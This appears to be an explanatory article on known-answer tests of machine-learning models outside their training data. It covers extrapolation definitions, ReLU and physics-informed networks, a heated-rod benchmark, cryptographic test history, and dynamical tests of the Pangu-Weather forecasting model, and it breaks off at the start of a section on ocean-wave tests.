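# Known-answer tests of whether learned components work outside their training data

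## What a known-answer test is and why held-out accuracy is not enough

A known-answer test runs a program on an input whose correct output is already known and checks whether the program's output matches it. In machine learning, the input is deliberately unlike the model's training data, and the correct output comes from a source other than the model, such as a formula, an exact calculation, a law of physics or a measurement. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a model that performs well on familiar data will still perform well when conditions change. The model can be a complete system, such as a weather forecasting model, or part of a larger program, such as a neural network that simulates clouds within a conventional climate simulation. Both count as learned components because someone fitted them to data instead of writing out their rules.

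Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, give the example of a clinical decision model trained on patients between 25 and 60 years old. Its training distribution is the range of cases in those patients' records and how often each kind occurs. Before using the model, a hospital would normally run a held-out test, in which it fits the model to some of the records and checks its decisions on the rest. But none of those records come from 80-year-olds. If an 80-year-old arrives, the model produces a recommendation by the same arithmetic as before, with no sign that the patient is outside the age range it was trained on. This is extrapolation, a response to an input outside the region the training data cover, and the held-out score gives no evidence of how good that recommendation will be.

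Two different models can easily score the same on every held-out test of this kind. The force that pulls a rigid pendulum back towards rest is proportional to sin x, where x is its angle in radians, and for small angles sin x is almost equal to x. Suppose one model computes sin x, another computes x, and both are tested on swings of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Their predictions differ by less than 0.0002 over that range, so they score the same if the instrument reads to the nearest hundredth, and collecting more small swings will not separate them. But a pendulum balanced exactly upright, at x = π, feels no sideways pull, so the right answer there is 0. The model that computes sin x gets this right, while the other predicts 3.14.

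Real models with similar held-out accuracy can also perform differently outside their training data, though the contrast is less clean. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained five kinds of model to predict the formation energy of crystals, which is the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and can fall below zero for bad ones. On a random held-out fifth of a large materials database, a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals (LLM-Prop) scored 0.981 and a much simpler collection of decision trees (XGBoost) scored 0.979. The team then removed every compound containing a chosen element, trained on what remained, and tested on the removed compounds. LLM-Prop came last on most of the elements they tried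 it on. An unseen element is just an unfamiliar token to a language model. The team suspects that the other models had an advantage because they describe atoms by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so an unseen element still resembles some elements in the training data.

Across the whole set of left-out elements, models with better held-out scores tended to do better. But this tendency did not hold in the hardest cases. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, a random forest ranked best or second best of the five models despite having the worst held-out error. For molecules, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) likewise found that a strong link between held-out performance and performance outside the training data is not guaranteed. The problem can also arise when no element is deliberately removed. Li, DeCost and colleagues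 (2022) showed that models with excellent benchmark scores, trained on the 2018 version of a materials database, could do severely worse on compounds added by 2021.

### The parts of the test and the sources of answers

A known-answer test needs an input outside the training data, a reference answer that the tester obtained without using the component, and a tolerance that the tester fixed in advance. The tester must also state how the input differs from the training data, for instance a larger value, a longer sequence or a new combination, because "out of distribution" means little on its own. The reference answer can easily lose its independence by accident. If the same simulator produced the training data and the reference answers, the component and the reference share the simulator's errors, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. The tester needs to fix the tolerance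 in advance because a learned component's numbers almost never match a reference exactly, and anyone who sees the error first can choose a tolerance large enough to accept it.

Most good tests add a control case, an ordinary input from the training distribution that goes through the same set-up. If the component fails there too, the likely cause is a wrong unit or a garbled file, and the tester can't yet conclude anything from the failure on the unusual input.

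Reference answers are not equally good. One sensible way to order them is by how many other things could be to blame when the component and the reference disagree. From strongest to weakest:

1. A closed formula: anyone can evaluate it, to as many digits as they like.
2. An exact algorithm, such as long addition: the answer is certain as long as the code is right, and short code is easy to check.
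3. An exact constraint or conservation law, such as constant total energy in an isolated system: a violation proves an error, but a wrong answer can still satisfy the law.
4. A rule planted by whoever made the data: its maker knows it for certain, but the training data may fit some other rule just as well.
5. Textbook theory for a limiting case: it is exact only in the limit, so the tester has to argue that the test comes close enough.
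6. A trusted simulator: it reaches cases that no theory covers, and it brings its own approximations and bugs.
7. An observation: it is real, and it comes with measurement error, mixed causes and very few examples of the extreme cases that matter most.

Observation comes last because a mismatch with it is hard to trace to the model. When a forecast misses a storm, the cause might be the model, the starting data, the instruments or chaos, whereas if a component gets a known formula wrong, the error is in the component. Observation still matters, because most of these models are meant for the real world, and one that matches every formula but misses actual storms is no use to a forecaster. The order is also only rough, since a careful measurement is a better test than a poor simulator.

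### Known answers in cryptography and numerical code

Known-answer testing is much older than its use on learned components. In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, needed to check whether manufacturers' chips correctly carried out the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method for encrypting 64-bit blocks of data with a 56-bit key. There were far too many combinations of block and key to try them all. *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Gait, 1977) describes a set of 291 test cases that took less than five minutes to run.

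The cases work because their designers knew the structure of DES. Several of its steps are linear, meaning they only shuffle, copy or combine bits. A linear step that handles each basis vector correctly (here, a block with a single bit switched on) handles every block correctly, so 272 cases cover those steps. The remaining parts are lookup tables, and this shortcut does not work for them. The Bureau ran nearly 200 random trials until it found sets of 19 inputs that together used every table entry at least once. As a further check, the chip and the Bureau's own unit ran side by side for up to eight hours on randomly generated data.

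The term "known-answer test" appears in NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-1*, a 1994 standard for encryption modules. It requires each module to run its algorithm at startup on "data for which the correct output is already known". If the output doesn't equal the stored answer, the module fails and must stop all encryption and release no data. A module may skip the test if it contains two independent implementations and continually compares their outputs with each other instead of with a known answer. Known-answer tests are still in use. NIST's *CAVP Testing* page, updated in April 2025, offers known-answer files for newer ciphers, with a warning that using them does not replace formal validation.

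Tests of learned components lack two things that cryptographic tests have: exact equality and full coverage. A tolerance can replace exact equality, but coverage is harder to replace. Nobody has a specification of a neural network's internal rules, so nobody can choose a set of inputs, like the 291 in the cryptographic test, that is known to exercise every rule. A correct response is therefore evidence about that input and, with further argument, similar inputs.

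Engineers who write programs to solve differential equations have a different problem, which is that most equations of practical interest have no known exact solution to compare with. Their way round it is the method of manufactured solutions: choose the answer first, then work out which question it answers. Take the equation −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u equal to 0 at both ends. It describes, among other things, the steady temperature u of a rod with a heat source f and ends held at zero. Choose

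u(x) = sin(πx),

which is zero at both ends, as required. Differentiating once gives u′ = π cos(πx), and differentiating again gives u″ = −π² sin(πx). So the source term has to be

f(x) = π² sin(πx).

The tester feeds this f to the solver, does not tell it u, and compares the output with sin(πx).

A basic solver cuts the interval into steps of width h and replaces u″ at each grid point by (left neighbour − 2 × the point itself + right neighbour)/h². With h = 1/2 there is only one interior point, and the equation becomes 8U = π², so U = 1.234, where the true value is 1. With steps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the solver's value at the midpoint is 1.053, 1.013 and 1.003. Each halving of the step cuts the error by about four, as the theory of this scheme predicts. Checking this rate is a sharper test than checking closeness alone, because a program that mistakenly read f half a step too far to the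 left would still produce a plausible arch, but on fine grids each halving of the step would only halve its largest error.

The same method can test a learned solver. If its training sources were all smooth and gentle, the tester can choose u = sin(5πx) and give the solver f = 25π² sin(5πx), a source 25 times as strong that changes sign four times along the rod. The correct solution still has amplitude 1, and the tester knows it everywhere without running another solver. The method cannot show that −u″ = f is the right equation for the rod.

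### What counts as outside the training data

With one variable, it is easy to tell when a value is outside the training data, as 80 is outside a range of 25 to 60. With several variables, a case can be outside the data even when each value is within its own range. Yousefzadeh and Cao suppose that the Hispanic patients in the training records are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is then within the range of every variable, though the model has had no similar patient to learn from.

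The convex hull excludes this case. It is the smallest convex region containing all the training points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new point lies inside if it is a weighted average of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. An average can be entirely Hispanic only if all the weight is on Hispanic patients, and none of them is over 40, so the 50-year-old is outside. Many writers define interpolation as responding inside the hull and extrapolation as responding outside it.

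Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this definition fails when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, with one or more numbers per pixel. They start from a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. This is because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had pointed out, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary, so even a typical new point lies outside the hull in some direction.

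The chance that a new point falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, so it does not help that real images occupy only a thin, curved part of the space of possible pixels. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with points along a one-dimensional curve winding through many dimensions. Replacing pixels with the features that a trained network computes did not help either. They took randomly chosen features from a trained image network and measured how many test images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They concluded that being inside or outside the hull is no guide to whether a model will generalise, since such networks classify new images very well.

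Most replies to this have kept some role for the hull. Yousefzadeh and Cao agree that a point outside the hull need not be out of distribution, but they cite evidence that both people and models make more mistakes there, and they want models to report how far outside each case lies. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, measured those distances for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found them modest, from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) takes up the suggestion of an enlarged hull because the strict one may be too conservative.

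A further result from Yousefzadeh and Mollick seems to weaken the case for using the hull more than they suggest. They moved each test image to the nearest point on the hull, so that classifying it no longer counted as extrapolation, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The moved images were blurry mixtures that people would also struggle to name. The hull is therefore close to useless as a boundary of safe operation for raw images, though it is still useful for a test that varies two or three physical quantities, such as temperature and wind speed.

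Another option is to measure density, which is how much training data lies near the new point. A hospital with patients aged 25 to 35 and 50 to 60 has no data near 42, although 42 is inside both the range and the hull. We can also measure density in the model's representation, the list of numbers a network computes internally for each input. Inputs that the network treats alike lie close together in this representation. Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the same idea.

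Li, Rubungo and colleagues used this measure on their materials models, and it changed how they interpreted their own results. They had set up more than 700 tests that looked like extrapolation, each leaving out an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. Most were easy. With a single element left out, ALIGNN, a network that works on the graph of atoms and bonds, scored an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and even XGBoost did so in 68%. When the team mapped the representations, most of the supposedly new materials lay among the training data. This was true of 92% of the structures with five or more elements, in a test where the training set had none, and of 93% of the structures containing an element from the fifth row of the table. An earlier paper had presented success on structures with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large networks.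 The journal version of Li and colleagues' study, published in 2025, keeps the conclusion that most such tests reflect interpolation.

Those percentages are open to dispute. The team used UMAP to reduce the representations to two dimensions before measuring density. Balestriero and colleagues had tested eight other dimension-reduction techniques on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every point lies outside the convex hull of the rest, and none of the two-dimensional results preserved that property. So 92% may well be too high. Using a model's own representation to judge whether an input is new is also somewhat circular, because a network that wrongly maps two different materials to the same place will make the new one look familiar.

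Still, the measure does track errors, though imperfectly. When oxygen was left out of the training data, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the training region and R² for them was close to 0, while some of those inside scored above 0.9. More training data had opposite effects on the two sorts of test. It steadily reduced the error on structures with five or more elements, but on hydrogen compounds in a larger database, increasing the number of hydrogen-free training examples from 10,000 to 1,000,000 made the error five times as large.

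None of these definitions is generally accepted. The choice between them matters a great deal when a model passes a known-answer test, but hardly matters when it fails, because the response is wrong whichever side of a boundary the input lies on. If a model predicts five-element crystals correctly, this shows that it can extrapolate only if those crystals were really new to it, and the number of elements alone is not enough to establish that. Perturbation suites, which move an input away from the training data in planned steps, make a pass easier to interpret because the tester can see how far the input can be moved before the responses stop being correct.

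## Simple functions and heat flow, where the exact answer is a formula

The simplest known-answer tests use a formula such as y = x². Suppose a small neural network trains on points with x between −1 and 1 and fits them closely. It consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With one layer of n units, the network computes

f(x) = c + a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙx + bₙ).

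Each term is flat on one side of a point and a sloping straight line on the other. The sum is therefore a chain of straight segments with at most n bends, and it is a single straight line to the right of the last bend. More layers allow more bends, but the number is still finite.

To fit x² near x = 1, the network's last segment inside the data has to pass close to the point (1, 1) with a slope close to 2, the slope of the curve there. If the network doesn't bend again, it predicts about 2x − 1 beyond the data. That gives 3 instead of 4 at x = 2, 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. The error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which is tiny just outside the data and grows without limit. As with the pendulum's small swings, more points between −1 and 1 don't help, because they only bring the line closer to 2x − 1.

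Training does not guarantee that condition, though. A bend at x = 5 would not increase the network's training error, because there are no training data there.

### How trained ReLU networks continue

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that training makes a ReLU network's output follow a nearly straight line soon after it leaves the training data. Their theorem concerns a point tv, which lies in any direction v from the origin, and a further step of length h in the same direction. As t grows, the change in the network's output over that step approaches β·h, where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε. The proof assumes a two-layer network trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting with infinite width, random starting weights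 with a particular scaling, and infinitely small training steps. But the same thing happened in their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths, widths and learning rates, where straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the data always had an R² above 0.99.

A ReLU network can only be right far from its data if the target is almost straight along every ray from the origin. The networks failed on sums of squares, cosines and square roots. Even a linear target needs suitable training data. For example, a single ReLU fits y = x perfectly on positive x but returns 0 for every negative x. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the training region extends in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training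 region were much larger.

Networks can also predict badly on this sort of test while reporting little uncertainty. Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, trained several small networks on 0.43x² − 0.41 within an interval and scored them outside it. Each also estimated the variance of its predictions. For an ensemble of ten networks, the mean squared error was 306 higher outside the interval than inside, while the predicted variance was only 0.5 higher. An ensemble's uncertainty is measured by how much its members disagree, and all ten probably extrapolated in much the same wrong way. One of Haq's own designs predicted a variance 2,547 higher outside the interval, but its mean squared error was 3,511 higher.

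The choice of function matters too, because a good known-answer test needs a target on which a trivial guess has a large error. On the sine wave 1.54 sin(2.39x), the same kind of ensemble had an error only 1.1 higher outside the interval than inside. The wave never goes far from zero, so always answering 0 would give an error of about 1.2. The small increase therefore doesn't show that the ensemble works outside the interval.

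### Building the right shape into the network

The straight-line result also suggests building the curved part of the problem into the input or the architecture, so that the network doesn't have to learn it. If the input is u = x² instead of x, the target becomes y = u, and a straight continuation is correct. Xu and colleagues tried several versions of this idea. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic well with two layers but not with four, since repeated squaring produces higher powers.

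A more useful example is finding shortest paths in a network of roads. The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm updates the distance to each junction u by

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of road from v to u).

Graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring points, usually add up what arrives from the neighbours. The learned part then has to approximate the minimum, which isn't linear. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the learned part only has to add. In the experiments, this version did better on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and road lengths.

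For bodies moving under gravity, the team instead changed the inputs, combining each pair's mass and separation as in Newton's law. This added no information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. These changes made much less difference within the training range, so a held-out test from that range would give little reason to prefer the better design. However, the designer has to already know the right form or search for it, so passing the test reflects the designer's knowledge as much as what the network learned from data.

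### A guarantee for very smooth functions

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, September 2026) gives a more optimistic theory for targets that are holomorphic, which means that they remain differentiable when their inputs take complex values in a region around the training data. This smoothness is so strong that a function's values on a small interval fix its values throughout the connected region where it stays holomorphic, so the training data can in principle contain enough information to determine the function outside their range.

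The theory also assumes a known bound on the function's size in that region and, for problems with very many variables, that the function depends more and more smoothly on the later ones. Training inputs lie between −1 and 1 in each variable. Test inputs can come from any distribution inside a larger box, from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ in variable i. With m training examples, and leaving aside noise, the largest error anywhere in the box shrinks in proportion to

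(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p),

where p is between 0 and 1. With p = 1/2, and ignoring the logarithm, ten times the data gives a tenth of the error.

A faster rate is guaranteed only on a smaller box. If every variable has the same limit ω, the guarantee requires ω < (r + 1/r)/2, where r = (1 + s)^(p/(2 − p)) and s measures how far the smoothness extends. A function of one variable that is holomorphic in an ellipse reaching out to 8 on either side has s = 7. With p = 1/2, r is 2, so ω must be below 1.25. As p approaches 1, this bound rises to about 4, but the exponent in the rate approaches 0, so extra data hardly help.

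In the theory, "stable" refers to how errors in the data affect the result. A polynomial of degree n can extrapolate a function of one variable very accurately, but it may magnify small errors by as much as n(ω + √(ω² − 1))ⁿ, which is about 5 million for degree 10 and ω = 2. Limiting the magnification requires low degrees, and the error then shrinks much more slowly than it does inside the training range. With very many variables, the error inside the range already shrinks at this slower kind of rate, and Adcock and colleagues show that extrapolating to a suitable box of constant width keeps that rate. They prove similar results for operators, which turn one function into another, such as a heat source into a temperature.

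This is consistent with the straight-line theorem. The function x² is smooth, and a polynomial fit recovers it exactly, so the failure at x = 10 comes from the ReLU network and its training. Adcock and colleagues prove their guarantee for polynomials and for specially built networks that imitate polynomials, with hidden weights restricted to a fixed set of values. These networks use tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so they also go flat far enough outside their box. The two results hardly conflict near the data, since the line 2x − 1 differs from x² by only 0.06 at x = 1.25.

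The practical benefit is less clear. The paper describes its polynomial method as generally impractical to compute and its networks as some way from those in normal use. But it also reports that more conventional networks, trained on a formula for aircraft wing weight and on fluid flow, made smaller errors outside the training distribution as the training set grew. The theory does not cover running a learned equation solver past the times it trained on, which is a common kind of extrapolation.

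### The heated rod

Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, tested extrapolation in time on a problem with a textbook solution, so they had no need to manufacture one. A metal rod one metre long starts at 20 °C. Its right end suddenly goes to 80 °C while the left end stays at 20 °C, and heat spreads along it. Let x be the position from 0 to 1, and let θ be the temperature rescaled so that 20 °C is 0 and 80 °C is 1. Time enters as the Fourier number Fo, which for this rod is the number of seconds divided by 100,000. The equation is ∂θ/∂Fo = ∂²θ/∂x², and its exact solution is

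θ(x, Fo) = x + Σ [2(−1)ⁿ/(nπ)] sin(nπx) e^(−n²π²Fo), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The models trained only on Fo from 0.001 to 0.009, or 100 to 900 seconds after the heating began, and were tested on both earlier and later times. Predicting later times is easier because diffusion smooths the profile and shrinks errors. Predicting earlier times requires undoing that smoothing. From Fo = 0.001 back to 0.0006, the first wave in the sum grows by 0.4%, but the twentieth grows nearly fivefold, along with any error in it.

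One model was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of earlier temperature profiles and predicts the next. The other was a physics-informed neural network (PINN), whose training penalises it for violating the heat equation as well as for missing the data. Each had a plain version and a version adapted to the problem. The adapted recurrent network measured time as √Fo, because heat penetrates to a depth proportional to √Fo. It also gave more weight to errors at the ends of the rod and blended each new profile with the previous one to keep errors from building up. The adapted PINN used a logarithmic time scale and had the correct end temperatures built in, and the difficult early times were added to its training gradually.

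The table gives the average absolute error in θ, where 0.01 is 0.6 °C. The last column gives the error from reusing the exact profile at the nearest edge of the training window instead of running the model. At early times, the average of θ along the rod is 2√(Fo/π), so this error is the difference between two such averages.

| Fo (time) | Recurrent, plain | Recurrent, adapted | PINN, plain | PINN, adapted | Reused profile |
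|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00075 (75 s) | – | 0.0063 | – | 0.0072 | 0.0048 |
| 0.00085 (85 s) | – | 0.0051 | – | 0.0016 | 0.0028 |
| 0.0009 (90 s) | 0.0239 | 0.0060 | 0.0588 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| 0.0091 (910 s) | 0.0105 | 0.0038 | 0.0284 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| 0.0095 (950 s) | – | 0.0068 | – | – | 0.0029 |
| 0.012 (1,200 s) | – | 0.0159 | – | – | 0.0166 |

As expected, the plain models did badly, and worse going backward in time. At 90 seconds, the plain PINN had a larger error than the 0.034 that comes from assuming the rod had not warmed at all. The adaptations helped a great deal. At the furthest point backward, Fo = 0.0006, the adapted recurrent network still had an R² of 0.964. In control cases inside the window, its average errors were 0.0061 at Fo = 0.002 and 0.0024 at Fo = 0.007, so it lost little accuracy just outside the window.

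Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that both adapted models extrapolate accurately looks too generous given the last column. The adapted recurrent network did worse than the reused profile at five of the six times and only slightly better at the sixth. A high R² is easy to get in these tests because they stay so close to the training window that the right answer has barely changed. The formula could have supplied answers up to the final steady state, where θ = x, but the reported tests stop at 1,200 seconds.

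The team's printed formula also has a problem. Its coefficient, 2[(−1)ⁿ − 1]/(nπ), describes a rod starting at θ = x − 1 instead of 0. This may be a misprint. If the same formula generated the data, the reused profile's errors would double. The adapted models would then have smaller errors than the reused profile at 75 and 1,200 seconds, but the recurrent one would still have larger errors at 90 and 910 seconds. Setting Fo = 0 in the formula and comparing the result with the stated starting temperature would catch such a mistake.

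The recurrent network also had help that it wouldn't have in use, because the team checked each prediction against the exact answer before adding it to the model's history. They also describe adjusting the extrapolation settings until the predictions were accurate enough. The adapted PINN received the starting temperature and had to satisfy the heat equation at points earlier than the window. Its backward predictions therefore lie between a known start and known data, which makes the task much easier than reconstructing the past from later profiles alone.

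### Physics-informed networks past their last training time

When a PINN gets neither data nor the equation beyond its time window, the results are much worse. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) trained one network on each of two problems for times from 0 to 1 and tested it from 1 to 2. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid forming a shock, the relative error, measured against a fine numerical simulation, rose from 3.9% to 31.8%.

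The second problem was a weight on a spring with friction, which has an exact solution. The error went from 1.13% to 2,007%. The larger figure is inflated because the error is divided by the size of the true motion, and friction cuts the swing to 14% of its starting size by time 1 and to 2% by time 2. Even so, a model that always answered 0 would have an error of only 100%. The network stopped oscillating at about time 1 and drifted to a constant position near −1.19, when the weight should have been settling at 0. Training had penalised violations of the equation only up to time 1, so nothing made the network follow the equation after that.

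A tester can check whether a prediction satisfies the equation without knowing the right answer. For Burgers' equation, Patkhedkar and colleagues also tested the time range from 0.5 to 1.5, half of which is past the end of training. The average squared violation of the equation was about 150 times its value on the training window, while the error had risen only to 5.9%. This evidence is thin because they trained only one network per problem, but it suggests that the violation can give an early warning.

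### From small tests to large models

Small tests like these are useful for refuting general claims about a method. The x² and spring examples, which anyone can rerun in minutes, show that a network can fit the data closely, or obey an equation inside the training window, without learning the underlying rule. Such tests can also show why a method fails, provided the tester changes one thing at a time. Yadav and colleagues compared plain models with versions that had several changes at once, so their scores don't show which change mattered.

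A pass on one problem is harder to carry over to another. Yadav and colleagues propose validating a method on a solvable benchmark before trusting it where nobody can check the answer. But the √Fo clock suits the rod because heat spreads a distance proportional to the square root of time. A wave travels a distance proportional to time, so the same clock would be wrong for it, and a pass on the rod would not reveal this.

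We can't conclude much about a particular large model from either result. The straight-line theorem doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most language models, because they multiply internal signals together and so aren't piecewise linear. A large model's training data may also include the cases that a small experiment deliberately left out. Finding out how such a model behaves outside its data requires testing that model on inputs whose correct answers are still known from theory.

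## An AI weather model in four textbook experiments

Pangu-Weather is a transformer from the Chinese company Huawei that forecasts global weather. Its developers trained it on the years 1979 to 2017 of ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Pangu-Weather contains no equations of motion. It takes in wind, temperature, humidity and pressure on a quarter-degree grid and predicts the same quantities 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours later, with a separately trained network for each step. Longer forecasts come from feeding the output back in. By 2023, models of this kind were about as accurate as the best physical ones. They may have learned how air moves, or only how to continue familiar sequences of weather maps.

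In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested a deep-learning weather model with four experiments whose outcomes atmospheric scientists already knew from theory and observation. In each, they disturbed one region of an otherwise steady atmosphere and tracked how the effects spread.

### Holding the average atmosphere steady

The natural background for such a test is the average atmosphere of a season. But if Pangu-Weather receives the average winter as input, it outputs a slightly different state, partly because storms help to maintain the real average and the average map has none. The effects of any added disturbance would then be mixed with this drift.

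Hakim and Masanam removed the drift by subtracting it at every step. Let N be one step of Pangu-Weather and m the average state. The drift is d = N(m) − m, and the experiment runs by the rule

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − d + f,

where x is the state of the atmosphere and f is an optional constant push, such as heating. If x(t) = m and f = 0, the next state is N(m) − N(m) + m = m, so nothing ever changes. For example, if the model cools some point by 0.4 °C in a day when it starts from the average, the rule adds 0.4 °C back each day.

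Suppose the state is m plus a disturbance x′. After one step, its departure from the average is N(m + x′) − N(m) + f. This formula is exact for disturbances of any size. It gives zero when there is no disturbance and no push, so any departure must come from what the tester put in. However, d acts as an artificial source of heat and wind, and it stays the same even after the atmosphere has moved far from its average.

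### The four experiments

The heating experiment warmed the air by 0.1 K a day in a region centred on the equator at 120°E, near Indonesia, and reaching 15° north and south. Taroh Matsuno in 1966 and Adrian Gill in 1980 had worked out the steady response to such heating. Air flows in along the equator, and a low-pressure swirl forms in each hemisphere towards the western end of the heating. Later work added a chain of highs and lows that curves away towards the poles and is strongest in the winter hemisphere.

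Pangu-Weather produced both patterns. Meteorologists measure the chain by the height, usually around 5.5 km, at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its surface value. A dip in this height corresponds to low pressure. By day 20, the largest changes exceeded 100 m. Matsuno and Gill's theory can confirm the shape of the response near the equator but not the size of these changes, because it describes a final steady state and the chain was still growing quickly.

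For the second experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed a trough, a dip in the 500 hPa height, at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. They gave the other variables the values that usually accompany such a trough and faded the disturbance to zero at a distance of 2,000 km. Based on theory and observation, a surface storm should form east of the trough, and new highs and lows should appear further downstream because the disturbance's energy travels faster than the trough itself. After two days, the model had a surface cyclone east of the trough. By day 4, the packet of waves had reached western North America, and the cyclone lay almost directly under the trough, as in a mature storm. Smaller lows with warm centres developed behind it, resembling the "polar lows" of real Pacific winters. When the team repeated the run with average summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and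 there were no polar lows.

The third experiment started with a 100 m dip in the 500 hPa height and left everything else at its average, so no wind accompanied the dip. Away from the equator, winds normally blow along the height contours in geostrophic balance, where the pressure force towards the low balances the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation. Air that starts from rest should first flow into the low and then, in the northern hemisphere, turn right until it follows the contours.

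If the pressure force per kilogram has a constant strength P, then after time t the air is moving at (P/c) sin(ct) towards the low and (P/c)(1 − cos(ct)) to the right of that direction. Here c is the strength of the Coriolis effect, about 0.34 radians per hour at 40°N. The wind has then turned by an angle of ct/2, which is 10° after one hour, 29° after three, 58° after six and 90° after about nine.

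In Pangu-Weather, the wind after one hour was about 5 m/s and blew into the low, which had weakened to 89 m. After three hours, the wind was about 10 m/s and had turned clockwise, and the low had weakened to 74 m. After six hours, the wind was nearly parallel to the contours everywhere, and the low had weakened to 58 m. The sequence and rough timing are right. The wind seems to turn somewhat faster than in the calculation, but this is not necessarily an error, because the calculation ignores the jet stream and the weakening of the low.

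In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed low-pressure systems of various strengths in the tropical Atlantic, in average conditions for July to September. Real hurricanes grow from such lows, but probably only from fairly strong ones, and get their energy from condensing water vapour. In the model, lows less than about 5 hPa deep did not intensify, while deeper ones intensified rapidly. Stronger storms also took more northerly tracks, as theory predicts. When they set the humidity to zero, a disturbance that had previously become a hurricane died away. This last result is only weak evidence that the model learned the physics, because storms almost never grow in dry air in the training data, and the model could have simply learned that association.

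### How far the inference goes

In all four experiments, a local disturbance did not immediately change the forecast all over the world. Before running the tests, Hakim and Masanam had expected that it would, because nothing in the training prevents it. In the real atmosphere, even sound travels only about 1,200 km in an hour, and most weather signals are far slower. The tests could easily have gone the other way, so the results are evidence against the idea that the model simply retrieves whole weather maps that resemble its input. They do not show that the model has learned the equations of motion. In ERA5 too, the weather an hour from now depends mostly on nearby weather, so ignoring distant places helps a model minimise forecast error.

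The paper concluded that Pangu-Weather "encodes realistic physics" in these experiments, and described the agreement as qualitative and the choice of experiments as subjective. It set no tolerance in advance, so it is hard to say what result, unless obviously absurd, would have counted as a failure. An extra run with the dip on the equator gave a more mixed result. The winds turned right north of the equator and left south of it, as they should. But the webinar slides *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Hakim, 2025) listed two things that did not look good: the response was too localised, with no long waves, and the output jumped whenever the run switched between the networks for different time steps.

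They also didn't run a physical model beside Pangu-Weather. Hakim explains that physical models are harder to start from artificial states, and that their land, sea and surface conditions would inevitably differ. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, made such a comparison for NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional equation solver for air motion with learned components. They started NeuralGCM from 526 real winter cyclones over the western North Pacific. To compare it with physical models, they let both kinds run freely for decades. NeuralGCM did about as well as the physical models, though it overestimated the cyclones' tracks and extent. The result can't settle the question about Pangu-Weather, because NeuralGCM has the equations of motion built in.

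The choice of experiments matters, because other textbook tests give worse results. In both theory and physical models, very small differences in the starting state grow extremely fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast (the butterfly effect). Selz and Craig found in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* that the AI model they tested completely failed to reproduce this effect. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a 100 m dip but wrongly to a tiny one.

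These inputs differed from the training data by combining a smooth background with an isolated disturbance. The background, an average state, lies inside the convex hull of the training data, though it is smoother than any single day the model trained on. The local disturbances were mostly of ordinary size. A warmer climate is unfamiliar in another way, because it pushes many values past their usual range everywhere and keeps them there. Success in these four experiments is therefore little evidence about forecasts for an ocean 4 °C warmer.

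### Artificial swell and missing sea ice

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has since applied the method to much more unusual inputs. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) extended the centre's AI forecasting system to ocean waves and sea ice. In one test, they placed patches of swell with periods of 25 to 30 seconds in an otherwise calm ocean. The training data contained no swell without wind-driven waves.

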